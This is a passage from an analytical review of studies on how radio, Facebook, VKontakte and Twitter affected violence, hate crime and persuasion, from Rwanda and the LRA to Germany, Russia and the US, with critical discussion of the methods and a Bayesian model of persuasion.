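A one-standard-deviation increase in messaging also reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by about 1% each. Small amounts of messaging had almost no effect. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) did not make up for its losses by abducting more people, but it looted more, especially food, probably because weakened groups were struggling to survive.

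The 3% is a fall in the number of deaths plus one, because many squares had no deaths in a given year and the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. In a square that would otherwise have had 0.1 deaths a year, a 3% fall from 1.1 is 0.033 deaths, or about a third of the deaths there. This helps to explain how such small percentages can add up to a large total.

According to *Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, the messages prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned, or 14%. In the 2018 version, the figures were 2,222–2,586 deaths prevented and 520 returnees. The totals fell by about half between drafts, so they clearly depend a lot on how the researchers calculated them, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

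Even the lower total implies almost four deaths prevented per extra returnee, which seems high given that some returnees were captives rather than fighters. The messages may also have restrained people who stayed with the LRA. Alternatively, LRA groups may have moved out of range and killed people elsewhere, which would make the messages look more effective than they were. Armand and colleagues looked for spillovers between squares and found no strong evidence of them.

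Nobody could observe the rebels listening, so the researchers surveyed former LRA members in Congo. Of those surveyed, 65.5% said they had heard the messages themselves, 94% that they had heard other members discuss them, and 67% that the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. Invisible Children, which supported the programme, put that last figure at 89%. But in *A Note on Defection Messaging*, Ross recounts a conversation with Tim Allen, an anthropologist who has long studied the LRA and who thought people vastly overstated the role of radio.

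The statistical estimate of 14% is far below what returnees said. Surveys of returnees leave out everyone who heard the messages and stayed, and a message can influence a decision that someone would have made anyway. In Rwanda, by contrast, most of the perpetrators Straus surveyed denied that radio had led them to take part. People's own accounts seem to be a poor guide to how much a broadcast mattered, and they can overstate or understate its effect.

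Armand and colleagues also cite two findings from South Sudan. In two counties, 65% of households had heard messages aimed at the LRA, although only 27% could receive the signal at home. That supports Danning's argument that people listen well beyond the places with good reception. The messages also unintentionally made civilians more afraid of an LRA attack.

### Crop prices and the decision to leave

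Armand and colleagues combined world prices with maps of where farmers had grown cotton and groundnuts to test whether the messages' effect depended on crop prices. A one-standard-deviation rise in the cotton price strengthened the messages' effect on deaths by about 1 percentage point, and a similar rise in the groundnut oil price weakened it by about the same amount. These changes are large relative to the average effect of 3%.

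One explanation from economic theory is that fighters find civilian life more attractive when smallholders earn more from a crop, and find staying in the armed group more attractive when goods it can easily steal become more valuable. Cotton fits the first pattern. Groundnuts may fit the second, since hungry rebels can eat them, but smallholders grow them too, and the researchers could not pinpoint the reason for the groundnut result. The explanation also came after the results, because the researchers had picked these two crops from a long list using a statistical procedure for finding the best predictors of deaths.

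The more general claim that the same message has more effect when listeners have something to go home to is plausible, and it does not depend on the findings for particular crops. The broadcasts could tell fighters that surrender was safe, but they could not provide a living afterwards or make the authorities trustworthy. Good Authority reports that recent escapees preferred to surrender to American troops because they were afraid of the Ugandan authorities.

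### A soap opera about reconciliation

Ten years after the Rwandan genocide, the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera called *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"). In the story, two villages fall out over land and government favours, and one eventually attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. The script never mentioned Hutus or Tutsis, because the censors would not have allowed it.

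In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested the programme with a randomised experiment, so the result does not depend on treating differences in terrain as random. Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community took part. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group on a portable stereo.

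The programme did not persuade listeners of its explicit lessons. They were no more likely than the health group to believe that violence builds up gradually, or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe the programme's lesson that people can recover from trauma. Many rejected the lesson about gradual violence because of their own experience, including one who said the violence had fallen on them "like a sudden rain".

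Listeners did change their perception of social norms, meaning what people around them do or ought to do. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening to *Musekeweya*. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences.

Listeners' behaviour changed in the same direction. At the end, the researchers gave each group a stereo and cassettes to share and quietly noted the discussion. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed handing everything to the local official, and the rest agreed. Members of the *Musekeweya* groups more often objected, and some suggested managing the stereo together. In all six pairs, the *Musekeweya* group had the higher combined count of objections and remarks about cooperation. If the programme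 had no effect, that would happen about once in 64 times.

The contrast between norms and beliefs has two weaknesses. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a norm, though it could equally be a belief. Some belief questions also left little room for improvement. For example, the health group already scored 3.65 out of 4 on whether intermarriage helps peace. But other beliefs had plenty of room to change and did not, so the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

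Listening together may have been essential because it let each person see how the neighbours reacted to the programme, as people might have done in a Rwandan bar in 1994. Someone listening alone would not see those reactions. Paluck suggests that the same kind of social pressure can promote ethnic violence or restrain it. The experiment also guaranteed an audience, whereas an ordinary broadcaster has to attract one.

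### State radio and ethnic identity

Rwanda's government runs a much larger reconciliation programme through schools, compulsory community work and Radio Rwanda. It wants people to think of themselves as Rwandans rather than as Hutus or Tutsis. This also serves the government's own interests, because the Tutsi-led movement that ended the genocide still governs a mostly Hutu country.

*Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) compared 438 people in 52 villages with and without reception of Radio Rwanda, controlling for RTLM's former coverage and for genocide prosecutions. To measure how readily participants thought in ethnic terms, the researchers showed them pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each with a neutral statement, and later asked which man had made which statement. Someone who sorts faces by ethnicity will tend to confuse one Hutu with another, or one Tutsi with another. Participants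 in villages with reception were 10–13 percentage points less likely to sort the men by ethnicity.

They were also 15.6 pp more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a shared task. In a trust game, where players decide how much money to risk on another person's honesty, they offered 47% more to members of the other ethnic group. Offers within their own group did not change, so the radio does not seem to have made people more trusting in general.

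Critics of the government say that Rwandans only pretend to be reconciled. They have good reason to, because the law punishes a vaguely defined "genocide ideology" and the ruling party has informants in the villages. To test for pretence, Blouin and Mukand had some people play the trust game in public and others in private. Among people without radio reception, public offers were over 25% higher than private ones, which looks like pretence, but among people with reception the two were about the same.

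That is good evidence that the radio changed more than outward behaviour, but it is not conclusive, because people who had heard more about the law might have been careful even when researchers promised them privacy, though the picture test is harder to fake. It is also unclear which message worked, because the official message is inconsistent. Baldwin points out in *Constructing identity through commemoration* that the state refuses to recognise ethnicity for most of the year but discusses it openly during the annual commemoration of the genocide.

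These results do not contradict Paluck's. Blouin and Mukand studied years of broadcasts rather than a year of monthly sessions, and they measured trust and habits of thought, not agreement with a theory of how violence starts. Neither study shows whether Rwandans would be less likely to kill in another crisis.

### The BBC and the Italian resistance

From October 1943 to May 1945, partisans in occupied Italy fought German troops and Italian fascists while the Allies advanced from the south. The BBC's Italian service, Radio Londra, broadcast news and propaganda for the general public and coded messages for the partisans. A phrase such as "The hen laid an egg" could signal to a particular group that an airdrop of weapons was coming.

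*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspots instead of hills to find accidental differences in reception. The BBC's signals reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots alter the ionosphere, so reception changed from month to month, by different amounts in different towns. The researchers compared each of 5,873 municipalities with itself over time and removed any change that affected the whole country in a given month. Neither broadcasters nor partisans could have arranged the local changes, because the BBC could not predict them and its transmitters stayed the same.

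There is no monthly record of partisan activity in each town, so the study counts the times that Nazi or fascist forces killed people in response to resistance. The average was 0.05 per municipality per month. A signal one standard deviation stronger added about 0.16, or three times the average. But that standard deviation includes permanent differences between towns and nationwide changes between months, which the method removes. The remaining variation in signal strength must have been smaller, so few towns can have seen an increase that large.

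To check the result, Gagliarducci and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with imaginary BBC signals based on sunspots from 1947 to 2017. These almost never produced as large an effect. They also found that the BBC signal had no statistically significant effect on violence unrelated to the resistance, such as racial killings or killings by retreating troops, but this check is weaker than they suggest. The estimate is less precise than the one for direct retaliation, but almost as large relative to the average for that type of violence (about 2.1 times, against 2.3). Some of the apparent effect on the resistance may therefore reflect something that made the occupiers more violent in general.

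### Coordination or conversion?

Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that the BBC mainly coordinated people who were already resisting and did little to win over others. Their main evidence is that reception in the same month had an effect, while reception over the previous two or four months did not. If the broadcasts had turned people against the regime, the effect should have lasted. According to an article by Bocconi University, this argument convinced Guido Tabellini, one of the researchers.

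The effect was also larger in the months around a city's liberation, when partisan attacks were most useful to the Allies. It was smaller when the Allies were bombing German-held infrastructure nearby, perhaps because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away. Fascist radio and the Allies' own stations inside Italy, which broadcast only propaganda, had small effects that were barely significant.

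This is convincing evidence that the BBC helped to coordinate the resistance, but it is little evidence either way on whether the BBC also changed minds. By late 1943 the BBC had been broadcasting to Italy for four years. In an Allied survey in Sicily that autumn, 61% of respondents said they had listened to it, on average 18 times a month. A month of bad reception could make partisans miss an airdrop, but it would hardly undo years of listening. A study that relies on monthly changes in reception would miss most of the persuasion that built up over those years, however strong it was.

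The researchers also found no link between BBC reception and votes in the 1946 election, but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. A signal one decibel stronger could have raised or lowered the Communist vote by about 5 percentage points. The Allies also supplied partisans of all political affiliations, so it is unclear which party successful BBC propaganda should have helped.

Coded messages, at least, cannot have worked by persuasion, because only people who were already involved could understand them. An AI threat model that covers only changed opinions would leave out this kind of influence.

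### Broadcasting as a defence

These studies show that radio can reduce violence or hostility as well as increase them. They give less support to the idea that a government can cancel out hostile propaganda by answering it, because none measured that. Most areas where the LRA was most active had no other FM signal, so the appeals had little competition. RTLM had been off the air for ten years when *Musekeweya* began. The BBC did have a rival in fascist radio, but Gagliarducci and colleagues did not test whether the BBC changed the minds of people who listened to fascist broadcasts.

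A new station in Rwanda would also have had little time. The genocide lasted about 100 days, whereas the first appeals to the LRA came more than ten years after that war began, and the main expansion, around 2010, came after more than twenty. The station would have had to find an audience and earn its trust within weeks, and the LRA results suggest that a few minutes of broadcasts a day would not have been enough.

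The LRA broadcasts also depended on friendly authorities. Governments allowed the stations to operate, and the amnesty gave them something true and useful to broadcast. In Rwanda in 1994, by contrast, the authorities were organising the killing. A foreign broadcaster can sometimes reach listeners despite a hostile government, as the BBC did in Italy, although the fascists jammed its signal and threatened listeners with two months in prison. But it cannot protect the people who act on what they hear. The BBC's success in Italy was measured by counting reprisals, and those that killed civilians increased proportionally more than those that killed partisans.

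Rwanda's government now controls the media so tightly that its message faces little challenge. That control may have helped it reduce ethnic hostility, but it would also help a government that wanted to increase hostility, as extremists' control of radio did in 1994. *Musekeweya* was unusual in encouraging listeners to question their leaders, which a state broadcaster has little reason to do.

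## Social media and hate crimes

Unlike radio listeners, social media users write most of the messages, can find others who share their unusual views, and can see who agrees with a post. Software also chooses which posts each person sees. These differences could make hostile messages more effective, or they could mean that the messages mostly reach people who already agree.

Researchers cannot use terrain to study the effects of Facebook because it does not determine who can use the site. They have relied on other sources of chance variation in exposure to social media, such as internet outages and the home cities of a website founder's fellow students.

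### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and early 2017, two German organisations recorded 3,335 incidents against them. Two thirds were damage to refugee homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tested whether Facebook contributed to these attacks.

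The working-paper version, Müller and Schwarz (2019), covers 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. For each week, the researchers counted the posts mentioning refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party opposed to immigration. For each municipality, they counted the residents who had been active on that page and whose profiles showed where they lived, about 3 per 10,000 inhabitants on average. In simplified form, they estimated

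attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect + controls + error

The town and week effects work like the town and election effects in the study of Nazi radio. The coefficient β shows whether, when the AfD page had many posts about refugees, attacks rose more in towns with many users of the page than in towns with few.

The researchers compared two towns one standard deviation apart in AfD page users. Between a quiet week and a busy one (one standard deviation below and above the average number of posts), attacks rose more in the town with more users. The difference was 35% of the average attack rate, or about 26% with every control included at once.

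Towns with more AfD voters did not show the same pattern, so the measure captures more than support for the party. But people active on a party's page are probably more committed than its ordinary voters, and a town with many of them might react more violently to alarming news even without Facebook.

### Nutella as a measure of Facebook use

To measure Facebook use without relying on far-right users, Müller and Schwarz also located 21,915 users of the German Facebook page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. This measure became the main target of criticism in 2018, after the *New York Times* reported from an early draft of the paper that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average.

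In *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the study had too few users, spread over too many municipalities, to support its result. He also argued that events such as the New Year's Eve attacks in Cologne might have increased both Facebook activity and violence. The 50% figure described a difference between towns. The researchers had also told the newspaper that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence, and Cowen thought this figure was more relevant.

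In Tidey's article *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany* (2018), Schwarz replied that no data on Facebook use by municipality existed and that activity on the Nutella page was unrelated to far-right activity. Nieman Lab's *Is there really data that heavy Facebook use caused…erm, is correlated with…erm* (2018) also expresses doubt that the Nutella page was "a totally terrible proxy" for Facebook use.

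The measure is noisy, since the average municipality had about five identified Nutella users and more than a quarter had none. But random noise usually makes a real effect look smaller and seldom creates a false one, and the 2019 results are nearly the same with either page. The Cologne objection is harder to dismiss, because the week effect removes a shock that affected every town equally but not one that provoked more violence in some towns than in others.

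### Outages as natural experiments

Müller and Schwarz used outages to separate Facebook's effect from that of local feeling about refugees. They identified 313 severe internet outages, each affecting one municipality in one week, from users' reports of faults lasting at least a day. They also found newspaper reports of eight large outages of Facebook itself across Germany. Neither kind of outage should change how people in a town felt about refugees, so if Facebook played no part in the violence, the link between posts and attacks should have continued during the outages.

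Attacks were about 70% below average during internet outages and about 40% below in weeks when Facebook had an outage. Local people also posted and commented less on the AfD's Facebook page during internet outages, so they did not all switch to their phones. Replying to critics, Müller said that anyone who denied that social media spread hate crime would need to explain the effect of the outages (Newton, *Facebook's content moderation efforts face increasing skepticism*).

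Chance is one possible explanation for the internet outage results. With 3,335 incidents in almost 500,000 municipality-weeks, 313 typical municipality-weeks would have had about two attacks in total. If attacks happened at random, there would be none about one time in eight. Müller and Schwarz report similar results with a broader definition of outages that includes over 1,200 cases, but only about eight attacks would be expected in those. The estimate is also suspiciously large, at more than five times the size needed to cancel the link between posts and attacks. However, when Müller and Schwarz assigned imaginary outages at random 500 times, only 3% of the assignments gave as strong a result.

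The Facebook outages are better evidence. They affected the whole country, which would average about 240 attacks over eight weeks, and the estimated effect is close to the size needed to cancel the link. But eight events is a small sample, and the study treats the whole week as affected however short the outage was. If Facebook was down for only a few hours, a 40% fall in attacks over the week is hard to believe.

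Outages may also have delayed attacks instead of preventing them. Even if they prevented some, it is not clear how. Cowen doubted that racists would calm down after a few days without Facebook, and suggested that attackers were using it to organise, as they might once have used the telephone. Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook helped turn existing hatred into violence, not that it created the hatred.

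They found a statistically significant link with Facebook for arson, assault and property damage, but not for incidents at demonstrations, which probably need the most organising. This difference is not strong evidence against Cowen's explanation. Relative to the average number of such incidents, the estimate for demonstrations is about as large as the overall one, but it is less precise, so it cannot settle the question.

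### VKontakte and hate crime in Russia

An outage lasts a few days, so it can show little about how social media changes beliefs over years. A study of VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook, looked at longer-term effects. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006 while an undergraduate at Saint Petersburg State University. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were Durov's fellow students. Friends and relatives in their home cities joined next, and VK grew faster in those cities.

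*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) instruments for a city's VK use with the number of students from that city who attended the university at the same time as Durov. Cities that send many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways, so the paper controls for the numbers who studied there several years earlier or later. Among cities with equally strong ties to the university, those that happened to send more of their students in Durov's years should have more VK users. The numbers of earlier and later students did not predict VK use, which supports the design.

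The researchers compared VK use with hate crimes from 2007 to 2015 in 625 cities. They found no consistent effect on average, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city already was, which they measured by its 2003 vote for Rodina, a xenophobic party. According to a 2024 revision of the paper, 10% more VK users increased hate crimes by 21.7% in the city where Rodina had done best, and had almost no effect in the city where Rodina had done worst.

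The effect of social media on recorded hate crime was not largest in small cities with few newspapers, and it did not grow as VK did. Both patterns would be expected if social media had made crimes more likely to be recorded rather than more common. In a placebo test for 2004–2006, before VK existed, Bursztyn and colleagues found no significant increase in hate crime even in the most nationalist cities, though the records for those years are incomplete.

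### Persuasion or finding accomplices

VK could have increased hate crime by making people more hostile, or by helping people who were already hostile find accomplices. Bursztyn and colleagues looked for evidence of both.

The researchers measured hostility by surveying 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. They used a list experiment because people may hide such views. Half of the respondents saw four harmless statements and said how many they agreed with, but not which. The other half did the same with a list that added "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The second group agreed with 0.38 more statements on average, which implies that about 38% agreed with the added one, though nobody had to admit it. When the researchers asked directly, 33% admitted it.

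Where VK had 10% more users, the share who agreed with the hostile statement was 9.5 percentage points higher. That effect is too large to take literally. VK had 55 million users in 2011, well under half of Russia's population, so 10% more users would equal less than 5% of it. Each extra user would have to account for about two people becoming hostile. The typical city also had only about 20 respondents in each group, and the instrument is weaker than statisticians recommend. The survey is therefore better evidence that VK increased hostility than of the size of the increase.

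VK did not increase the share of people who admitted hostility when asked directly. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that VK increased the number of people with extreme views on both sides, which gave xenophobes more reason to fear disapproval. An ordinary opinion poll would have missed the change, and persuasion studies that only ask people directly about their prejudices could miss similar changes.

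VK had a larger effect on hate crimes committed by groups than on those committed by individuals, which is the main evidence that it helped people find accomplices. Crimes by individuals also rose when the victims were targeted for their ethnicity, and the researchers conclude that both persuasion and coordination played a part.

But persuasion alone would also increase crimes by groups more than crimes by individuals. Suppose 2% of a city's residents would attack someone if they met a willing partner, and that people meet at random. If propaganda raises that share by a tenth, to 2.2%, the number of willing pairs rises by 21%, because both people have to be willing. Crimes by pairs would then rise about twice as much as crimes by individuals, even though it is no easier for people to meet. The VK data are consistent with people finding accomplices online, but they do not show that this happened.

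A chatbot or an AI-run account could persuade someone or make a hateful group look bigger than it is, but it cannot physically take part in an attack. If social media does most of its harm by introducing violent people to each other, better arguments from AI would add little to that harm, while software that recommends contacts or groups could add more.

Bursztyn and colleagues also cite research showing that hate crimes fell after a German law required platforms to remove hateful posts. This suggests that public posts contribute to hate crimes as well as private organising, since attackers could still message each other.

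### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime

Twitter (now X) spread early among people who attended South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, in March 2007. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) used the home counties of those users much as Bursztyn and colleagues used the home cities of Durov's fellow students. Müller and Schwarz controlled for the home counties of the festival's followers who had joined Twitter before the festival.

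A discussion-paper version of *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2022) estimates that after Donald Trump's first presidential campaign began, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose 32% more in counties with one standard deviation more Twitter use. Before the campaign, hate crime had followed similar trends in counties with and without early Twitter users from the South by Southwest festival. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, a replication by Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues, also found 32%, so a simple calculation error is unlikely.

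One SD here means almost six times as many Twitter users, partly because the measure counts total users rather than users per capita. On the same estimate, 10% more Twitter users would mean about 1.5% more hate crimes. That is far below the 21.7% for VK, though the VK figure is for the most nationalist city and the Twitter figure is an average.

The two studies' results are more similar on where the effect occurred. Twitter use predicted a rise in hate crime only in counties that already had at least one organised hate group. As in Russia, this could be because hostile people were easier to persuade there or because they could find each other.

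Müller and Schwarz also tried to isolate the effect of Trump's own tweets. They used the days he played golf as an instrument, because he tweeted about Muslims more often on those days. The tweets predicted more hate crimes over the following days. This part of the study is less convincing, because Trump also tweeted more about the media and less about policy on golf days. His tweets about Muslims were also followed by more coverage of Muslims on cable news, especially Fox News, so some of the effect may have come from television, including among people who never used Twitter.

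### Experiments on feeds

None of these studies recorded what individual users saw, which depends on whom they follow and how the platform ranks posts. In the abstract of their 2021 article on Germany, Müller and Schwarz report that right-wing posts contained narrower and more loaded content than news reports, which they consider consistent with "echo chambers", where people mostly encounter views like their own. But this comparison covers only the content available to users and doesn't measure how reading it affected them.

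In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of ranking directly. For ten days, they used a large language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers as they browsed, showing them either more or less content hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. The reordering changed how people felt about the other party, and seeing more of the hostile content immediately made them sadder and angrier.

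This is stronger causal evidence than any comparison between cities, because the researchers controlled what changed in each feed. It also shows that a platform can alter political hostility without writing messages or persuading anyone to follow a new account.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe two earlier Facebook experiments with similar results. In one, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections became less polarized. In the other, Facebook users who saw more content from the opposing side came to view that side less negatively, but their political opinions did not change. Feelings about opponents may therefore be easier to shift than opinions on policy. The experiments do not establish whether such shifts affect violence. The Russian and American studies found more hate crime mainly in places that were already hostile, and an average change in feelings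 among volunteers is weak evidence about the few people in those places who might attack someone.

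## What the broadcast and social media studies show together

Most of these studies found that broadcasts or social media changed what people did, but the effect varied greatly between audiences. Comparing the cases helps show whether this variation follows a pattern. The comparison should also include studies that found small effects or none, and three more are useful here.

*From the Pulpit to the Polls* (McRae, 2025) uses the signal-strength design to study Salem Communications, an American company that combines Christian teaching with conservative political talk. Salem grew from 18 radio stations in 1994 to over 100 in 2005. The other two studies concern communist East Germany, where many observers thought Western broadcasts had helped protests spread. *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes* (Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, 2018) examines the uprising of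 June 1953, and *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television* (Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, 2015) examines the revolution of 1989.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Audience | Outcome | Effect | Persuasion rate | Who moved most | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLM, Rwanda, 1994 | Hutu villagers | People prosecuted for violence | +12–13% per SD | – | Militias; areas with less schooling | No data on listening |
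| Anti-Nazi news, Germany, 1930 | Voters | Nazi vote | −4.1 pp | 36.8% | Not known | Listeners per radio are a guess |
| Nazi radio, Germany, 1933 | Voters | Nazi vote | +2.9 pp | 9.8% | Districts with more self-employed and farm workers | Repression at the same time |
| Nazi radio, Germany, later 1930s | Townspeople | Deportations; antisemitic letters | +21%; +22% per SD | – | Towns with a history of antisemitism | Jewish emigration |
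| Hitler's speeches, 1927–1933 | Visited counties | Nazi vote | Mostly within 1 pp of zero | – | Voters in the April 1932 runoff | Few undecided voters attended |
| Father Coughlin, US, 1936 | Voters outside the South | Roosevelt's vote | −2.4 pp per SD | 28% | Catholic counties | Listening known only by state |
| Salem radio, US, 1992–1996 | Voters | Republican vote | +0.8 pp per SD | About 3% | Evangelical counties | Other conservative media were growing too |
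| Serbian radio, Croatia, 2007 | Croatian villagers | Extreme nationalist vote | +2.6 pp with reception | 3–4% | Villages the war had harmed less | Only 16 villages with reception |
| Russian television, Ukraine, 2014 | Voters near the border | Pro-Russian vote | Substantial rise | – | People already leaning towards Russia | Past votes may reflect earlier broadcasts |
| Appeals to the LRA, 2008–2015 | Rebels | Deaths | −3% per SD | – | Areas with over an hour of messages a day | Totals halved between drafts |
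| BBC, Italy, 1943–1945 | Partisans | Reprisals per town per month | +0.16 per SD | – | Towns close to liberation | Other violence may have risen too |
| Facebook, Germany, 2015–2017 | Users of a far-right page | Attacks on refugees | +35% of the average per SD of users, busy against quiet weeks | – | Not known | Few outages to test it with |
| VKontakte, Russia, 2007–2015 | City residents | Hate crimes | +21.7% in the most nationalist city for 10% more users | – | Nationalist cities | No consistent average effect |
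| Twitter, US, after 2015 | County residents | Anti-Muslim hate crimes | +32% per SD | – | Counties with hate groups | One SD is almost six times the users |
| Western broadcasts, East Germany, 1953 and 1989 | Residents | Protests | None found | – | – | News may have travelled beyond the signal |

Effects per standard deviation are hard to compare between rows. In Rwanda, one SD is a difference in how much of a village had reception, while in the LRA study it is a difference in daily minutes of messages. The outcomes differ even more. A 12% rise in the number of people who take part in killing is much worse than a 2.4 pp fall in a president's vote share, but it doesn't show that the broadcast was more persuasive.

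### Benchmark persuasion rates

Persuasion rates are meant to solve this problem, at least for votes. Adena and colleagues compare their rates with 12% for Fox News, 20% for the *Washington Post* subscriptions, and 65% for NTV, an independent Russian television channel that urged viewers in 1999 not to vote for the government's party. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put the usual range for news media at 6 to 20%. The rates for Salem and Serbian radio fall below that range, while those for Coughlin, NTV and the anti-Nazi news are above it.

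The three highest rates all come from messages that told people whom *not* to vote for, partly because of how the rates are calculated. Suppose that of 100 viewers, 30 would have voted for the governing party and 20 for the opposition, and that a broadcast leads 6 of the 30 to switch to the opposition and another 3 to stay at home. The same effect gives a rate of 30% if the broadcast is treated as an appeal to reject the government, since it persuaded 9 of that party's 30 voters, but only 7.5% if it is treated as an appeal to vote for the opposition, since it persuaded 6 of the 80 viewers who would not have done so anyway.

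The definition of the audience matters just as much. The 12% for Fox News would be much lower if the audience included casual viewers. The campaigns also ranged in length from five weeks of Nazi radio to several years of Fox News. A forecaster could reasonably use these rates to reject a claim that a broadcaster converts most of its audience, but not to rank broadcasters.

### How prior attitudes change the effect

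In most cases where researchers had some measure of prior attitudes, messages had more effect on people already inclined to accept them. The difference was sometimes very large. In German towns with a medieval pogrom, Nazi radio increased deportations and antisemitic letters 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as it did in the average town. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

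Danning cites similar results from elsewhere. One study found that broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism. Another found that campaigns against the Chinese minority in Indonesia led to riots only where local conditions made the accusations seem relevant.

People don't have to be irrational to react so differently. As Yanagizawa-Drott notes, many theories of persuasion assume that listeners follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a station accuses a minority of planning an attack, and a listener thinks the station is as likely to be honest as dishonest. An honest station makes the accusation only if it is true. A dishonest one always makes it. If the listener's prior probability that the accusation is true is *p*, then

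chance of hearing the accusation = *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)

belief in the accusation afterwards = *p* / [*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)]

trust in the station afterwards = 0.5*p* / [*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)]

| Belief before | Belief after | Trust in the station after (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The listener who starts at 0.1 moves by 8 points and decides that the station is almost certainly dishonest, while the listener who starts at 0.6 moves by 15 points and still trusts it somewhat. If the station then makes a second, unrelated accusation that each finds as plausible as the first, the sceptic's belief in it rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, but the other listener's rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A station that keeps making accusations therefore soon loses its influence over sceptics, but keeps much of it over people who found the accusations plausible.

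The bottom row may help to explain why Serbian radio had less effect in the Croatian villages that had suffered most in the war. People who are already almost certain can change their beliefs only a little. By this reasoning, a message should change beliefs most among people who find it plausible but are not yet convinced.

Whether people act on a belief also depends on how sure they need to be. A belief of 0.18 would rarely change a vote. But Danning points out that during a violent conflict, people may be so afraid of ignoring a true warning that even an extreme appeal seems reasonable. A frightened person might act on a belief of 0.18 if ignoring the warning could mean death. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from elections to wars, or the reverse.

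### Does propaganda really backfire?

In this example, the station is more likely to make the accusation if it is true than if it is false, so hearing it can only raise a listener's belief in it. Real backfire happens only if the loss of trust then affects something else.

Adena and colleagues suggest such a step, though they don't model it formally. They propose that Germans who knew the propaganda was false came to think worse of the regime. Suppose people judge the regime by its radio station, and their willingness to help it is the average of their belief in the accusation and their trust in the regime. The sceptic's willingness then falls from 0.30 to 0.14, despite a slightly stronger belief in the accusation, while the other listener's rises from 0.55 to 0.56. The equal weights are arbitrary, but they reproduce the pattern found in Germany, where propaganda backfired in tolerant towns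 and worked in hostile ones.

This distinction also helps reconcile the German result with survey experiments, which rarely find backfire. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made people believe the false claim more strongly. Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* reports that when people on opposite sides of an issue read the same information, both groups usually move in the same direction by similar amounts. These experiments measure whether people accept a claim, and the information rarely comes from a government or an enemy they already fear. So they provide little evidence about whether people will inform on a neighbour for a regime they have just caught lying.

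The evidence for backfire outside experiments is also limited. In Germany, it comes mainly from comparing towns with and without medieval pogroms. When Adena and colleagues instead grouped places by their 1924 nationalist vote or by land inequality, radio typically had no effect in the quarter of places with the lowest values. In Ukraine, only some hostile viewers moved the opposite way. The Croatian case is different because the Serbian stations were not trying to win over Croats. Overall, a hostile audience is more likely to ignore propaganda than to move the opposite way, though this may not hold when the audience already fears the sender.

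### Who controls the channel

The best evidence that control of a channel matters comes from Germany. Between 1923 and Hitler's appointment as chancellor, Nazi politicians appeared on the radio four times. In the five weeks before the March 1933 election they appeared 28 times, including 16 appearances by Hitler, and the only other party they allowed on air was their coalition partner. The effect of radio on the Nazi vote changed from negative to positive.

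A broadcaster can change votes without a monopoly. Coughlin bought airtime on commercial stations in a country with many newspapers. Serbian and Russian channels competed with the national broadcasters of neighbouring countries, and Salem competed with the rest of the American media. Nobody measured how much a rival's reply would reduce the effect, either in these cases or for the broadcasts meant as a defence.

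A rival channel can even help the government it competes with. East Germany's government controlled the domestic media, but most citizens could watch West German television. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that access to it increased support for the East German regime, mainly because it provided entertainment that made life there easier to bear. People who can hear the other side may not use the channel for politics.

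### Why campaign contact usually changes so few votes

Election campaigns in democracies give the strongest evidence against large effects of political messages. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments in the United States with nine of their own. The experiments tested real mail, phone calls, home visits and advertisements. These are the averages for the existing experiments:

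| Type of contact | Effect on votes or support (pp) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
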